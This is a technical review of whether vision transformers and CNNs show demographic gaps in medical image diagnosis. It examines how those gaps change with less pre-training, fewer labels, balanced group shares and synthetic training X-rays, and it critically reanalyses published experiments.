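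Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, drew a more general conclusion against transformers. They trained four ViTs and four CNNs to recognise chief executives, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers in web photographs. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each job, and the other had a stereotyped 9:1 ratio. When trained on the stereotyped set instead of the balanced one, the ViTs lost an average of 17 percentage points of accuracy and the CNNs lost 11, although one CNN lost 18.

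Mandal and colleagues attribute the difference partly to self-attention, which could let a ViT pick up clues to gender from the whole image. But Ghosal and colleagues found that restricting attention to nearby patches made their ViTs more dependent on shortcuts, which points the other way. Under-training is another possible explanation for the occupation results, because the ViTs had apparently not learned the task very well. The published figures imply that they were right less than half the time even after balanced training, while the CNNs were right about 55% to 75% of the time.

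ViTs can also differ from each other in their biases. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) found weaker social associations, such as between women and family, in larger ViTs than in smaller ones. ViTs trained on the same images with different methods sometimes had opposite associations. These tests measured similarities between a model's features, which may have little to do with diagnostic errors.

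### Medical comparisons

*Change is Hard* includes a comparison on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed any disease. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy in 12 groups, one for each combination of six patient categories and two labels (disease or no disease). Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first after ordinary training and then after the team retrained the final layer with equal weight on the two labels.

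| Pre-training | ResNet-50 (CNN) | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, with labels (1.2 million images) | 59.2 → 75.4 | 40.4 → 71.5 |
| ImageNet-1k, without labels (DINO) | 43.0 → 73.3 | 43.4 → 72.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels (14 million) | 45.3 → 69.9 | 47.5 → 71.3 |
| Instagram photographs, with hashtags (3.6 billion) | not tested | 52.5 → 71.3 |

The ViT's scores after ordinary training resemble the bird results. They rise from 40.4% to 52.5% as the labelled collection grows, and the ViT is far behind the CNN only with the smallest collection. The CNN, however, did worse with more pre-training, which neither explanation predicts. Its score of 59.2% may come from a lucky run. In the paper's main experiments, ordinary training on CheXpert averaged 41.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the paper gives no error bars for the scores in its comparison of pre-training.

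The scores after retraining also suggest a less worrying reading. About nine in ten of the X-rays carried the same label, so ordinary training produced models that did badly on the rarer label. Retraining the final layer to give both labels equal weight brought the ViT's score to between 71.3% and 72.3%, whatever its pre-training. Its features therefore seem to have been about equally useful for the worst-served group, and pre-training on 3.6 billion photographs gave no advantage over pre-training on 1.2 million.

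Some newer medical work offers indirect evidence in favour of transformers. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) gave rarer skin tones more weight in training. Two CNNs improved clearly and a ViT only modestly, and the paper takes this as a sign that CNNs are more vulnerable to imbalances in skin tone. The ViT's smaller improvement could also mean that the method suits ViTs less well.

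*Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) tested a tool that edits X-rays to hide the patient's sex and age. Replacing the tool's CNN encoder with a ViT made sex harder to recognise in the edited images, lowering the AUROC by roughly 0.10, to about 0.80. The ViT version also lacked the connections that carry fine detail past the encoder, and removing them may account for some of the drop. A CNN made the diagnoses, so the result doesn't show whether a diagnostic ViT would be fairer.

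The most direct medical comparison is small. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) trained three CNNs and one transformer, Swin-Unet, to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans. Every training set had 176 people, all Black or White, and the share of Black participants ranged from none to all. A second experiment varied the share of women in the same way. The team scored the outlines from 0 to 1 by their overlap with an expert's.

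Swin-Unet was the most sensitive to the racial mix of the training data. Its median score for Black participants varied by 0.21 across the training sets, compared with 0.048 for DeepLabv3+, the least sensitive CNN. (The paper reports a 9.1-fold difference, but these figures give about 4.4.) Swin-Unet's score for White participants varied by only 0.023, even though their share of the training data also ranged from all to none. So the number of images from a group can matter much more for one group than for another, as it did for the two age groups in the skin-lesion data.

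Swin-Unet was also the only one of the four models with pre-trained weights, and the models' training settings came from different sources, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of self-attention. The transformer's widest gap between White and Black participants was 0.18, compared with 0.088 for U-Net, one of the CNNs, but its widest gap between men and women was 0.015, compared with 0.042 for U-Net. A hospital that chose Swin-Unet over U-Net for its narrower sex gap could have ended up with about twice the race gap.

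## What happened to subgroup gaps when training was cut?

Few experiments have cut the training of a medical ViT and measured the effect on each patient group. In the two closest tests, race and sex gaps on chest X-rays widened slightly with less pre-training, and an age gap on retinal photographs mostly widened with fewer labelled images. Neither test reports repeated training runs, and chance could account for much of what they found. A gap can also narrow because the model now performs badly for every group.

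### Less pre-training on chest X-rays

In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) compared six foundation models, including four ViT-Base models. The ViTs were pre-trained without labels, using one of two methods. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, trains the network to match two altered copies of one image and tell them apart from copies of other images.

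The team fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert and tested it on 38,240 X-rays from other patients. They resampled the test images to balance the demographic groups and make each disease equally common in every group. The AUROCs below are percentages averaged over 14 labels. The gaps, in percentage points, are between women and men and between the best-served and worst-served groups among White, Asian and Black patients.

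| What varied | Pre-training | AUROC | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 200 epochs | 79.2 | 1.54 | 3.56 |
| | 400 epochs | 79.9 | 1.44 | 3.11 |
| | 800 epochs | 79.9 | 1.43 | 3.03 |
| Collection | CXR-14 | 80.0 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
| | CheXpert | 81.0 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| | Both | 81.4 | 1.29 | 2.82 |
| Share of CheXpert | 30% | 80.6 | 1.53 | 2.86 |
| | 100% | 81.0 | 1.49 | 2.85 |

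With 200 epochs instead of 800, the race gap was 0.53 points wider, the sex gap 0.11 points wider and the average AUROC 0.7 points lower. Nearly all of the difference arose between 200 and 400 epochs. If small groups' learning curves flatten later than the average, the race gap should keep narrowing after the average has levelled off. The race gap did narrow between 400 and 800 epochs, but only by 0.08 points.

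The comparison between CheXpert and CXR-14 is harder to interpret. CheXpert has about twice as many X-rays, and Khan and colleagues attribute its narrower gaps to its larger size. But pre-training on 30% of CheXpert, at most about 67,000 X-rays, also gave better results than pre-training on CXR-14, which has 112,120. The fine-tuning and test images also came from CheXpert, so the source of the pre-training images may have mattered more than their number. When the source stayed the same, more than tripling the number of images narrowed the race gap by 0.01 points and the sex gap by 0.04.

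Cutting the clinical stage of training had the largest effect. The team started with ViTs pre-trained on photographs and either fine-tuned every weight or trained only a final classifier (linear probing). With linear probing, the MAE model had an AUROC of 66.7%, a sex gap of 2.59 points and a race gap of 3.00. Full fine-tuning raised its AUROC to 79.3% and narrowed the gaps to 0.92 and 2.77. For MoCo v3, full fine-tuning narrowed the sex gap from 1.56 to 1.08 and the race gap from 3.66 to 3.00. Both methods used the same labelled images, so this comparison shows the effect of limited adaptation but gives little evidence about the effect of a data shortage.

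### Are differences this small real?

Khan and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much chance may have affected the results. A different sample of test patients would have given somewhat different scores. A second training run would also have produced a slightly different model, because the network sees the images in a random order.

A later experiment on CheXpert suggests how large the first effect is. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 classifiers, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine public networks, using the networks' frozen features. To estimate the gap that chance alone would produce, they redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times and measured how far each group's score moved from its original value. The median race gap in AUROC was 3.4 points,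 and the median gap expected from chance was 3.3. A gap typically had to exceed about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. The race gaps in the table above are all between 2.8 and 3.6 points.

This yardstick is probably too strict for the Khan experiment. Averaging over 14 labels removes some of the noise. Two models tested on the same X-rays also share much of their sampling error, so a difference between their gaps can be real even if neither gap is significant alone. Checking this requires a paired test, which compares the two models on the same resampled patients.

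Lotfinia and colleagues ran paired tests on ViTs that they had pre-trained further on chest X-rays. None of the 364 comparisons showed a significant change in the race gap in AUROC. In some of the pairs, one model was trained on 180,300 X-rays and the other on a racially balanced subset of 27,880, a cut of about 85%. But the balancing might have offset any harm from the cut, so these pairs can't isolate the effect of using less data.

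Randomness in training can strongly affect some measures of fairness. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact* describes 50 training runs of CheXNet, a CNN for chest X-rays. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) reports that overall performance barely changed from run to run, but for one finding, the gap in sensitivity between patient groups varied by up to 23 percentage points. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites similar variation in language models. Average AUROC should be steadier than sensitivity for a single finding, but one run per setting can't show whether it is steady to within half a point.

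Published confidence intervals for such gaps are wide. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports a gap of 5.1 points (interval 2.7 to 7.5) between groups defined by sex and race on CheXpert. Pre-training on synthetic X-rays reduced the gap to 3.8 points (interval 2.1 to 5.5). The two intervals overlap heavily, even though the 1.3-point drop is more than twice the effect of the extra epochs in the Khan experiment.

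In the Khan experiment, each step up in pre-training narrowed both the sex and race gaps, giving ten changes in the same direction. This consistency is the best argument that the effect is real. The changes aren't independent, because both gaps come from the same models and one model appears in two of the comparisons. Still, the pattern is more than a single lucky pair of runs would produce. It supports a small effect of pre-training on the gaps, though the experiment can't measure its size precisely.

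Some gaps may have little to do with pre-training. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a small ViT with random weights and no pre-training, using a classifier trained on up to 100,000 labelled X-rays. Within hospitals, its median race gap in the false-positive rate (the share of healthy images that a model flags) was 9.3 points. The median for the public pre-trained networks was almost the same, at 9.2 points, so too little pre-training is unlikely to explain this gap.

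### Photographs or X-rays?

Khan and colleagues also found that models pre-trained on chest X-rays were more accurate than those pre-trained on ordinary photographs, but had wider subgroup gaps. When the team combined the three models of each kind, the X-ray group had an AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 80.4% for the photograph group. Its sex gap was 1.39 points, compared with 0.78, and its race gap was 3.12 points, compared with 2.94. The MAE model pre-trained on X-rays had a wider race gap than a ViT trained from random weights.

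The researchers suspect the mix of patients in the X-ray collections. In CheXpert, 78% of the patients are White, 15% Asian and 7% Black, while the split between men and women is more even, at 59% to 41%. The contrastive X-ray model had narrower gaps than the MAE one, perhaps because contrastive training treats every image as its own class and so depends less on which group is most common.

The ViTs pre-trained on photographs were also fine-tuned for longer, 200 epochs compared with 100 for those pre-trained on X-rays, because the X-ray models converged faster. For MoCo v3, the photograph models also had more pre-training images, 1.3 million from ImageNet compared with about 336,000 from two X-ray collections. The photograph models may therefore have been fairer partly because they had more training overall.

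The direction of the race gap also changed. Models pre-trained on X-rays did better than average on White and Asian patients, while those pre-trained on photographs did better than average on Black patients. Two models can therefore both have a 3-point race gap but do worse on different racial groups. All six models did worse on women.

To separate the effects of the two training stages, the team fine-tuned the models again on equal numbers of images from White, Asian and Black patients. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which would leave roughly a fifth of the original images. All the pre-trained models now had narrower race gaps than the model trained from random weights, and the MAE model pre-trained on X-rays benefited especially. The models pre-trained on photographs still had narrower gaps than those pre-trained on X-rays in most cases.

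Khan and colleagues conclude that balanced fine-tuning can't fully remove bias from pre-training. The differences between models support this, since all of them were fine-tuned on the same balanced images. But a gap that remains after balancing doesn't necessarily come from pre-training, because the lowest achievable error may be higher for one group.

### Fewer labelled photographs of the retina

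Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, kept the pre-training fixed and reduced the number of labelled images. They started from RETFound, a ViT-Large pre-trained on ImageNet and then on 904,170 retinal photographs, none from South America. They used it to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of Brazilian patients.

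In the Brazilian collection, 6.4% of patients had the disease. The team therefore kept 1,416 of the collection's 16,266 images, half with the disease and half without, and used 60% of them for training. They fine-tuned RETFound on all the training images and on random subsets of them, and trained another ViT-Large from random weights on the same task. A dash below marks a value the paper shows only in a chart. AUROCs are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

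| Training images (approximate) | RETFound: AUROC | Age gap | Sex gap | Random start: AUROC | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (850) | 91.7 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 11.8 |
| 75% (640) | 86.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 63.1 | 34.2 | – |
| 50% (425) | 81.3 | 13.9 | 0.2 | 62.8 | – | 4.9 |
| 25% (210) | 68.9 | 24.0 | 0.03 | 60.7 | 8.5 | – |
| 10% (85) | 53.6 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 56.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

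RETFound's age gap grew from 7.5 to 24 points as the training set shrank to a quarter of its full size, while its sex gap almost disappeared. The ViT trained from random weights had much narrower gaps with 10% of the images than with all of them. Queiroz and colleagues conclude that a foundation model's age bias can increase when labels are scarce, even though RETFound was fairer than the other ViT when both were trained on all the data.

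The age result comes from very few test images. The test set had about 425, and 57% of the whole dataset came from people aged 51 to 75. If the test set had the same age mix, the other three groups (0–25, 26–50 and 76–100) would share about 180 images, and at least one group would have about 60 or fewer. With 30 ill and 30 healthy images, an AUROC of 85% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Subtracting the lowest of the four groups' scores from the highest also tends to exaggerate the difference, because chance affects which scores come out highest and lowest.

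The training subsets were drawn at random, so the smallest age groups could disappear from them altogether, as Queiroz and colleagues point out. They propose sampling within each group in future work. Every run lasted 50 epochs, so the model trained on 10% of the images also received only about a tenth as many weight updates. It may have failed partly because training stopped too soon.

The paper reports only one result for each training size. A different random quarter of the images might have given an age gap well above or below 24 points, and the uneven sequence of gaps (7.5, 16.4, 13.9 and 24 points) suggests a good deal of noise. The experiment is a reason to check age groups when labels are scarce, but it doesn't reliably show how much the gap would grow.

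### Why a failing model can look fair

With 10% of the training images, RETFound had an AUROC of 53.6%, barely better than guessing, and its age gap was not much wider than with the full training set. A model that guesses has an expected AUROC of 50% in every group, so any gap it shows comes from chance.

A simple calculation shows how the gap can open and close as a model learns. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy patients each follow a bell curve of the same width, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

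AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d is 0, the AUROC is 0.5. In the invented example below, the disease is harder to see in Group B, so d is always 70% as large there as in Group A.

| Stage of training | d in Group A | d in Group B | AUROC in Group A | AUROC in Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing learned | 0.2 | 0.14 | 56% | 54% | 2 points |
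| Weak | 1 | 0.7 | 76% | 69% | 7 points |
| Good | 2 | 1.4 | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| Nearly perfect | 4 | 2.8 | almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Group B has the same relative disadvantage throughout, but the gap is narrow for the best and worst models and wide for those in between. Cutting the training of a good model could therefore widen the gap slightly at first and then narrow it, while Group B's score keeps falling, from 84% to 54%.

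RETFound's age gaps roughly fit this pattern. The widest was at an AUROC of 68.9%, and those at 53.6% and 91.7% were narrower. The ViT trained from random weights never got above 65.3%. As it learned more, its best group reached an AUROC of about 90%, but its worst group stayed at or below 60%. Its gaps were narrower with fewer images because its best group lost accuracy. The gaps of 7.7 and 8.8 points that remained with 10% of the data could easily be due to chance, because the groups were so small.

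Finished models show a similar pattern. In *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal models, those with higher AUROCs tended to have wider gaps in error rates between demographic groups. The image-only models had the highest average AUROC and the widest age gap on a measure that combines sensitivity and false alarms, while multimodal language models had the narrowest. In the same benchmark, training a linear classifier on the features of six models that link images with text raised the AUROC of most of them and widened the fairness gap in all six.

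*FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several general and medical vision-language models had small fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, but performed much worse overall than the best models. The paper warns that a model can look fair by performing equally poorly for every group, and it uses a measure that accounts for both overall performance and the gap.

The gap can also stay flat when performance improves. In the paired tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, ViTs that learned from X-rays paired with written reports had a median AUROC 4.3 points higher than those that learned from unlabeled X-rays alone. The AUROC of the worst-served race group was significantly higher in 36 of 52 comparisons, but the race gap did not change significantly in any. An experiment that cuts training therefore needs to report worst-group performance alongside the gap.

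### When the best patients to learn from change

With few labelled images, a developer may have to choose which patients' scans to label. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, tested whether the best choice depends on how many images of the disease are available. (Three of the researchers had also worked on the Queiroz experiment.)

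The researchers fine-tuned models either only on patients under 60 or only on patients aged 60 and over, with the same number of images for each group. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, using EVA-X or DINOv3, a ViT pre-trained on general images. The other was to detect diabetic retinopathy in Brazilian retinal photographs, using DINOv3 or RETFound-Green, the retinal model trained with much less compute.

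The number of images with the disease rose from 100 to 500 for X-rays and from 100 to 400 for retinal photographs. The number without it stayed at 5,000 and 1,000. All the models for a task were tested on the same patients of all ages, using average precision, a close equivalent of AUPRC. For n images with the disease, the team calculated

D(n) = score after training on younger patients − score after training on older patients

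and then subtracted D at the smallest n from D at the largest. A positive result means that younger patients became relatively more useful for training as the number of diseased images grew. The intervals below are wider than usual, at 98.75%, to allow for the four comparisons.

| Task and model | Change in D (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, EVA-X | +6.2 | 3.9 to 8.5 |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv3 | −7.7 | −10.1 to −5.1 |
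| Diabetic retinopathy, RETFound-Green | −6.7 | −13.2 to −1.2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, DINOv3 | −6.7 | −11.3 to −1.9 |

With 100 diseased X-rays, EVA-X scored 64.3 after training on older patients and 59.6 after training on younger ones. With 500, it scored higher after training on younger patients, 67.0 against about 65.5. For DINOv3, trained on the same X-rays, the advantage shifted toward older patients as the number of diseased X-rays grew. RETFound-Green did better with younger patients' photographs at first, then with older patients' photographs as the training set grew. A rule for choosing which patients' images to label may therefore work for one model and labeling budget but fail for another.

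The team also trained EVA-X and RETFound-Green on mixed ages. With 100 diseased X-rays, EVA-X scored only 53.8 after mixed training, well below its score after training on either age group alone. By 500, mixed training had caught up. An enlarged heart was about seven times as common in older patients, so most of the diseased X-rays in the mixed set may have come from them, which could have let the model use age as a shortcut. An unlucky training run could also explain the low score. For RETFound-Green, mixed training beat training on older patients by 5.4 points with 300 diseased photographs, but there was no significant difference with 100 or 400.

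Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues warn that their intervals account for chance variation in the test sample but not for randomness in training. Adding diseased images while keeping the others fixed also raised the share of diseased images from 2% to 9% for X-rays and from 9% to 29% for retinal photographs. Some of the shifts may come from that change rather than from having more examples. The main results measure performance on all test patients together, and the team treated the gaps between age groups as exploratory. The experiment therefore shows that the value of a group's images can depend on the labelling budget, but not that a small budget widens the gap.

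### A larger test on older networks

The most carefully repeated experiment on pre-training and subgroups used CNNs. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) pre-trained networks with 24 million to 380 million weights on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million photographs. They then fine-tuned the networks to read mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They trained the best version of each model five times for mammograms and ten times for the other two tasks.

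More pre-training and larger networks improved the average results. Compared with a standard CNN pre-trained on ImageNet, the largest network with the most pre-training raised AUROC by 1.2 points on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and accuracy by 5.3 points on skin conditions. The team grouped mammograms by breast density, X-rays by age and skin conditions by skin tone, then measured how far the worst-served subgroup fell below the average. They found no systematic relationship between that shortfall and pre-training scale or network size, although particular choices affected some subgroups more than others.

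This weighs against a general rule that less pre-training means wider gaps, and the repeated runs make it stronger evidence than a single sequence of models would be. But even the least-trained networks had been trained on 1.3 million photographs, and fine-tuning for chest X-rays used 167,429 images. CNNs also need less data than ViTs, so the experiment may not have cut training enough to seriously under-train a ViT.

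Mustafa and colleagues also cut the labelled data. Their largest network matched the standard CNN using 62% of the mammograms, 41% of the chest X-rays and 30% of the skin cases. These figures are for overall performance, not performance within each subgroup.

### Do recent models report gaps at reduced data?

Developers often advertise that a foundation model needs few labels, but they usually support this claim only with average scores. In *OphMAE*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a model for optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina. They pre-trained it on 183,875 pairs of three-dimensional scans and flat images, then fine-tuned it on 500, 300 and 100 samples. They drew ten random subsets at each size and used the same test set throughout.

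On most tasks, accuracy fell only slightly when training was cut to 300 samples, but much more at 100, where the confidence intervals were also wider. For glaucoma, OphMAE still had an AUROC of 83% with 100 samples. These results are all averages over the whole test set.

In a separate comparison of groups, false-positive rates were often higher for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 45 to 64, and they differed more than fourfold for glaucoma and two other conditions. Chang and colleagues suggest that other age-related changes in the eye may make older patients' scans harder to interpret. The rates were not broken down by training size, so it is unknown whether the ratios would be higher or lower with 100 training samples.

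*Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) tested fairness with reduced data by training an image-text model on 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of its CheXpert training data and evaluating it on MIMIC-CXR. With 1% of the data, the AUROC was reasonable but fairness was limited. With 5% or more, the AUROC was within 3% of its full-data value and fairness was stable. The model included a method to reduce bias, so an ordinary ViT might need more data to reach the same point.

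The OphMAE experiment had most of what a proper test would need, with ten random training subsets at each size, a fixed test set, and the age, sex and race of most patients. Scoring each group separately in those runs would show whether its accuracy falls faster than the average as training data shrinks, and the spread across the ten subsets would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

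## Does adding images from the worse-served group close the gap?

Adding images from a worse-served group can narrow the gap if the model has seen too few examples from that group. It helps much less if the group's scans are harder to read, if its labels are wrong, or if the model relies on a shortcut that works better for other patients. A group's share of the training data is a poor guide to which of these problems is causing the gap.

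### The evidence for balance

In the best-known experiment in favour of balancing the training data, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from CXR-14, raising the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*). They gave the male and female sets equal numbers of cases of each disease, so that only the patients' sex differed. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data and tested the models on men and women separately.

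Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than after balanced training. But raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain. The same tendency appeared in CheXpert and with two other CNN designs. These results fit the idea that adding images of a group helps most when the group has few, and that images of the other sex also improve the model's performance on that group.

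Other evidence that balancing the training data helps is weaker because nobody changed the mix of training images to test it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a CNN did worse on under-represented age groups, especially the youngest and oldest. Those patients' X-rays may also be harder to read, so the result doesn't show that training on more of them would have helped.

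### Cases where balance made little difference

Even Larrazabal's results contain an exception. When trained only on women, the CNN still detected pneumothorax better in men than in women, as Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) point out in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for researchers.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50 CNN on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested it on equal numbers of men and women. They used one X-ray per patient because some patients in CXR-14 had as many as 184. For pneumothorax, men had the higher AUROC on CXR-14 whatever the training mix, but women had the higher AUROC on CheXpert.

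The team also trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on the other. A large sex gap appeared only when the models were tested on CXR-14, regardless of which dataset they were trained on. Because the gap depended on the test set, a lack of women in the training data is unlikely to be its main cause.

Sometimes only one of two groups needs its own images in the training data. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a substantial gap between men and women after training on mostly male patients, but the ordinary model did equally well on both sexes after training on 95% women.

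Adding images of one group can also help the other. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained a small CNN to detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, using training sets of 379 people that ranged from all men to all women. Accuracy tended to rise for both sexes as the share of women grew, but the effect was statistically significant only on a harder task, predicting which patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's. The researchers suggest that women in the study may have had more pronounced disease, which would make their scans more useful for training. A simple formula using age and three brain volumes outperformed the CNN and showed no significant effect of the training mix.

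Having the most images doesn't guarantee the best results. *FairLLaVA* reports that several vision-language models did worse on MIMIC-CXR for White patients, the largest group.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, before its last layer makes a diagnosis. The latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters when the pre-trained model represents that group's images differently from those of other groups.

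If a model represents fluid around the lungs the same way for men and women, a last layer that has learned to recognise it in men should also work for women. But the last layer needs examples from portable X-ray machines if the model represents their images differently.

Alloula and colleagues measure the separation with total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = the largest possible value of |P(S) − Q(S)|

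P and Q are the distributions of the two groups' representations, and S can be any region of the space they occupy. If 70% of one group's representations fall in some region but only 50% of the other's do, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The team calculated TV separately for ill and healthy patients and averaged the results, because otherwise a group could look different just because more of its patients were ill.

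Their theorem compares two models that share a frozen representation but have last layers trained on different group mixes. If TV is at most ε for both ill and healthy patients, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

So if the frozen network represents the groups almost identically, changing their shares can't affect one group's accuracy much unless it also affects overall accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which changes the representation. It also gives only a loose upper limit. With ε at 0.05, a group's accuracy could still change by 10 percentage points while overall accuracy stayed the same.

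For ordinary accuracy, the bound also holds only if the disease is equally common in both groups, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose 10% of all patients are ill, but 50% of one group are. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is 90% accurate overall, and so is a model that labels every patient healthy. In the group with more disease, the first model is still 90% accurate, but the second is only 50% accurate, even if TV is 0. In the experiments, the team used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which avoids this problem.

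### What happened when a group's share went from 0 to 100%

Alloula and colleagues ran experiments on coloured digits, online comments and two medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained a starting model on a random part of the data. They then made 11 fine-tuning sets for each attribute, such as sex, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points while keeping the total number of examples the same. Three starting models and three data splits gave nine runs at each share.

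The chest X-ray model was a CNN trained to detect fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR. The skin model was a ViT-B/16 trained to classify lesions as malignant or benign in HAM10000, a skin-image dataset. The table gives the estimated change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, as a group's share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups for each attribute.

| Dataset and attribute | All weights fine-tuned | Last layer only |
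|---|---|---|
| Skin: source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin: place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin: sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin: age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| X-ray: frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-ray: fixed or portable machine | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| X-ray: age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X-ray: sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-ray: race | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The chest X-ray model did about equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Most of the large effects appeared only when the team fine-tuned every weight, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

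The starting models had already seen every group, so even a model fine-tuned with a 0% share of a group had encountered such patients before. This may be why sex mattered so little here but clearly mattered in Larrazabal's CNNs. But the team also trained models from scratch and again found that accuracy fell more for an excluded group when its representations were more distinct.

Separation predicted these differences reasonably well. After full fine-tuning or training from scratch, the correlation between separation and a group's sensitivity to its share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. A group's share of the original training data did not predict sensitivity in any of the three real-world datasets. Groups that started with lower accuracy tended to gain more in the chest X-rays and online comments, but not in the skin images. The correlation for skin is based on only five attributes, and the smallest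 skin group had 60 images, too few for a reliable TV estimate.

Under-training may also play a role, based on the two medical datasets. When the team fine-tuned every weight, all four skin attributes had larger effects than any X-ray attribute. The skin model was a ViT that used 2,000 images for its starting model and 3,184 for fine-tuning, while the X-ray model was a CNN that used 33,237 and 22,353. A network that needs a lot of data but has few images might depend more on having examples from each group. But the task, the type of image and the network all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

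Alloula and colleagues then fine-tuned two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and a version of RAD-DINO. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or machine type raised average subgroup accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A developer could therefore measure separation first and use the result to decide which images to collect.

A low TV means that changing the two groups' shares of the images is unlikely to help, but the model may still serve one group worse. The experiments kept the total number of images fixed, so one group gained images only when the other lost them. A hospital that adds images without removing any may see a benefit for both groups. Balancing the fine-tuning data may still leave some of the gap, as it did with the race gap in the chest X-ray experiment by Khan and colleagues.

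### Can generated images fill the shortage?

When a hospital can't find enough patients from a group, it could generate artificial scans. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator for this called RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise into an image matching a written description.

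The team trained the image generator on about 66,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with descriptions that gave each patient's age, sex, race and findings. For every report in the training data, they requested eight new images, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Other networks checked the apparent age, sex and race in each image. After discarding images that failed these checks, the team had about 565,000.

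They pre-trained a CNN on these images and fine-tuned it on the 66,000 real ones. The baseline CNN started from ImageNet weights and trained on the same real images. The table gives the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in percentage points, first for the baseline and then for the CNN pre-trained on generated images.

| Test set and groups | Underdiagnosis gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
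| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 26.0 → 21.0 | 14.9 → 14.9 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 12.3 → 9.9 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 61.4 → 51.9 | 11.0 → 10.4 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 43.4 → 34.6 | 11.4 → 8.5 |
| CXR-14, sex and age | 34.9 → 26.9 | 21.0 → 16.8 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 60.3 → 49.0 | 29.5 → 31.5 |

The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average. Average AUROC rose by 6.5%, so the gap did not narrow because the model got worse for everyone. The remaining gaps are wide. On PadChest, the underdiagnosis rates of the best-served and worst-served groups still differed by 49 points, and the AUROC gap grew slightly.

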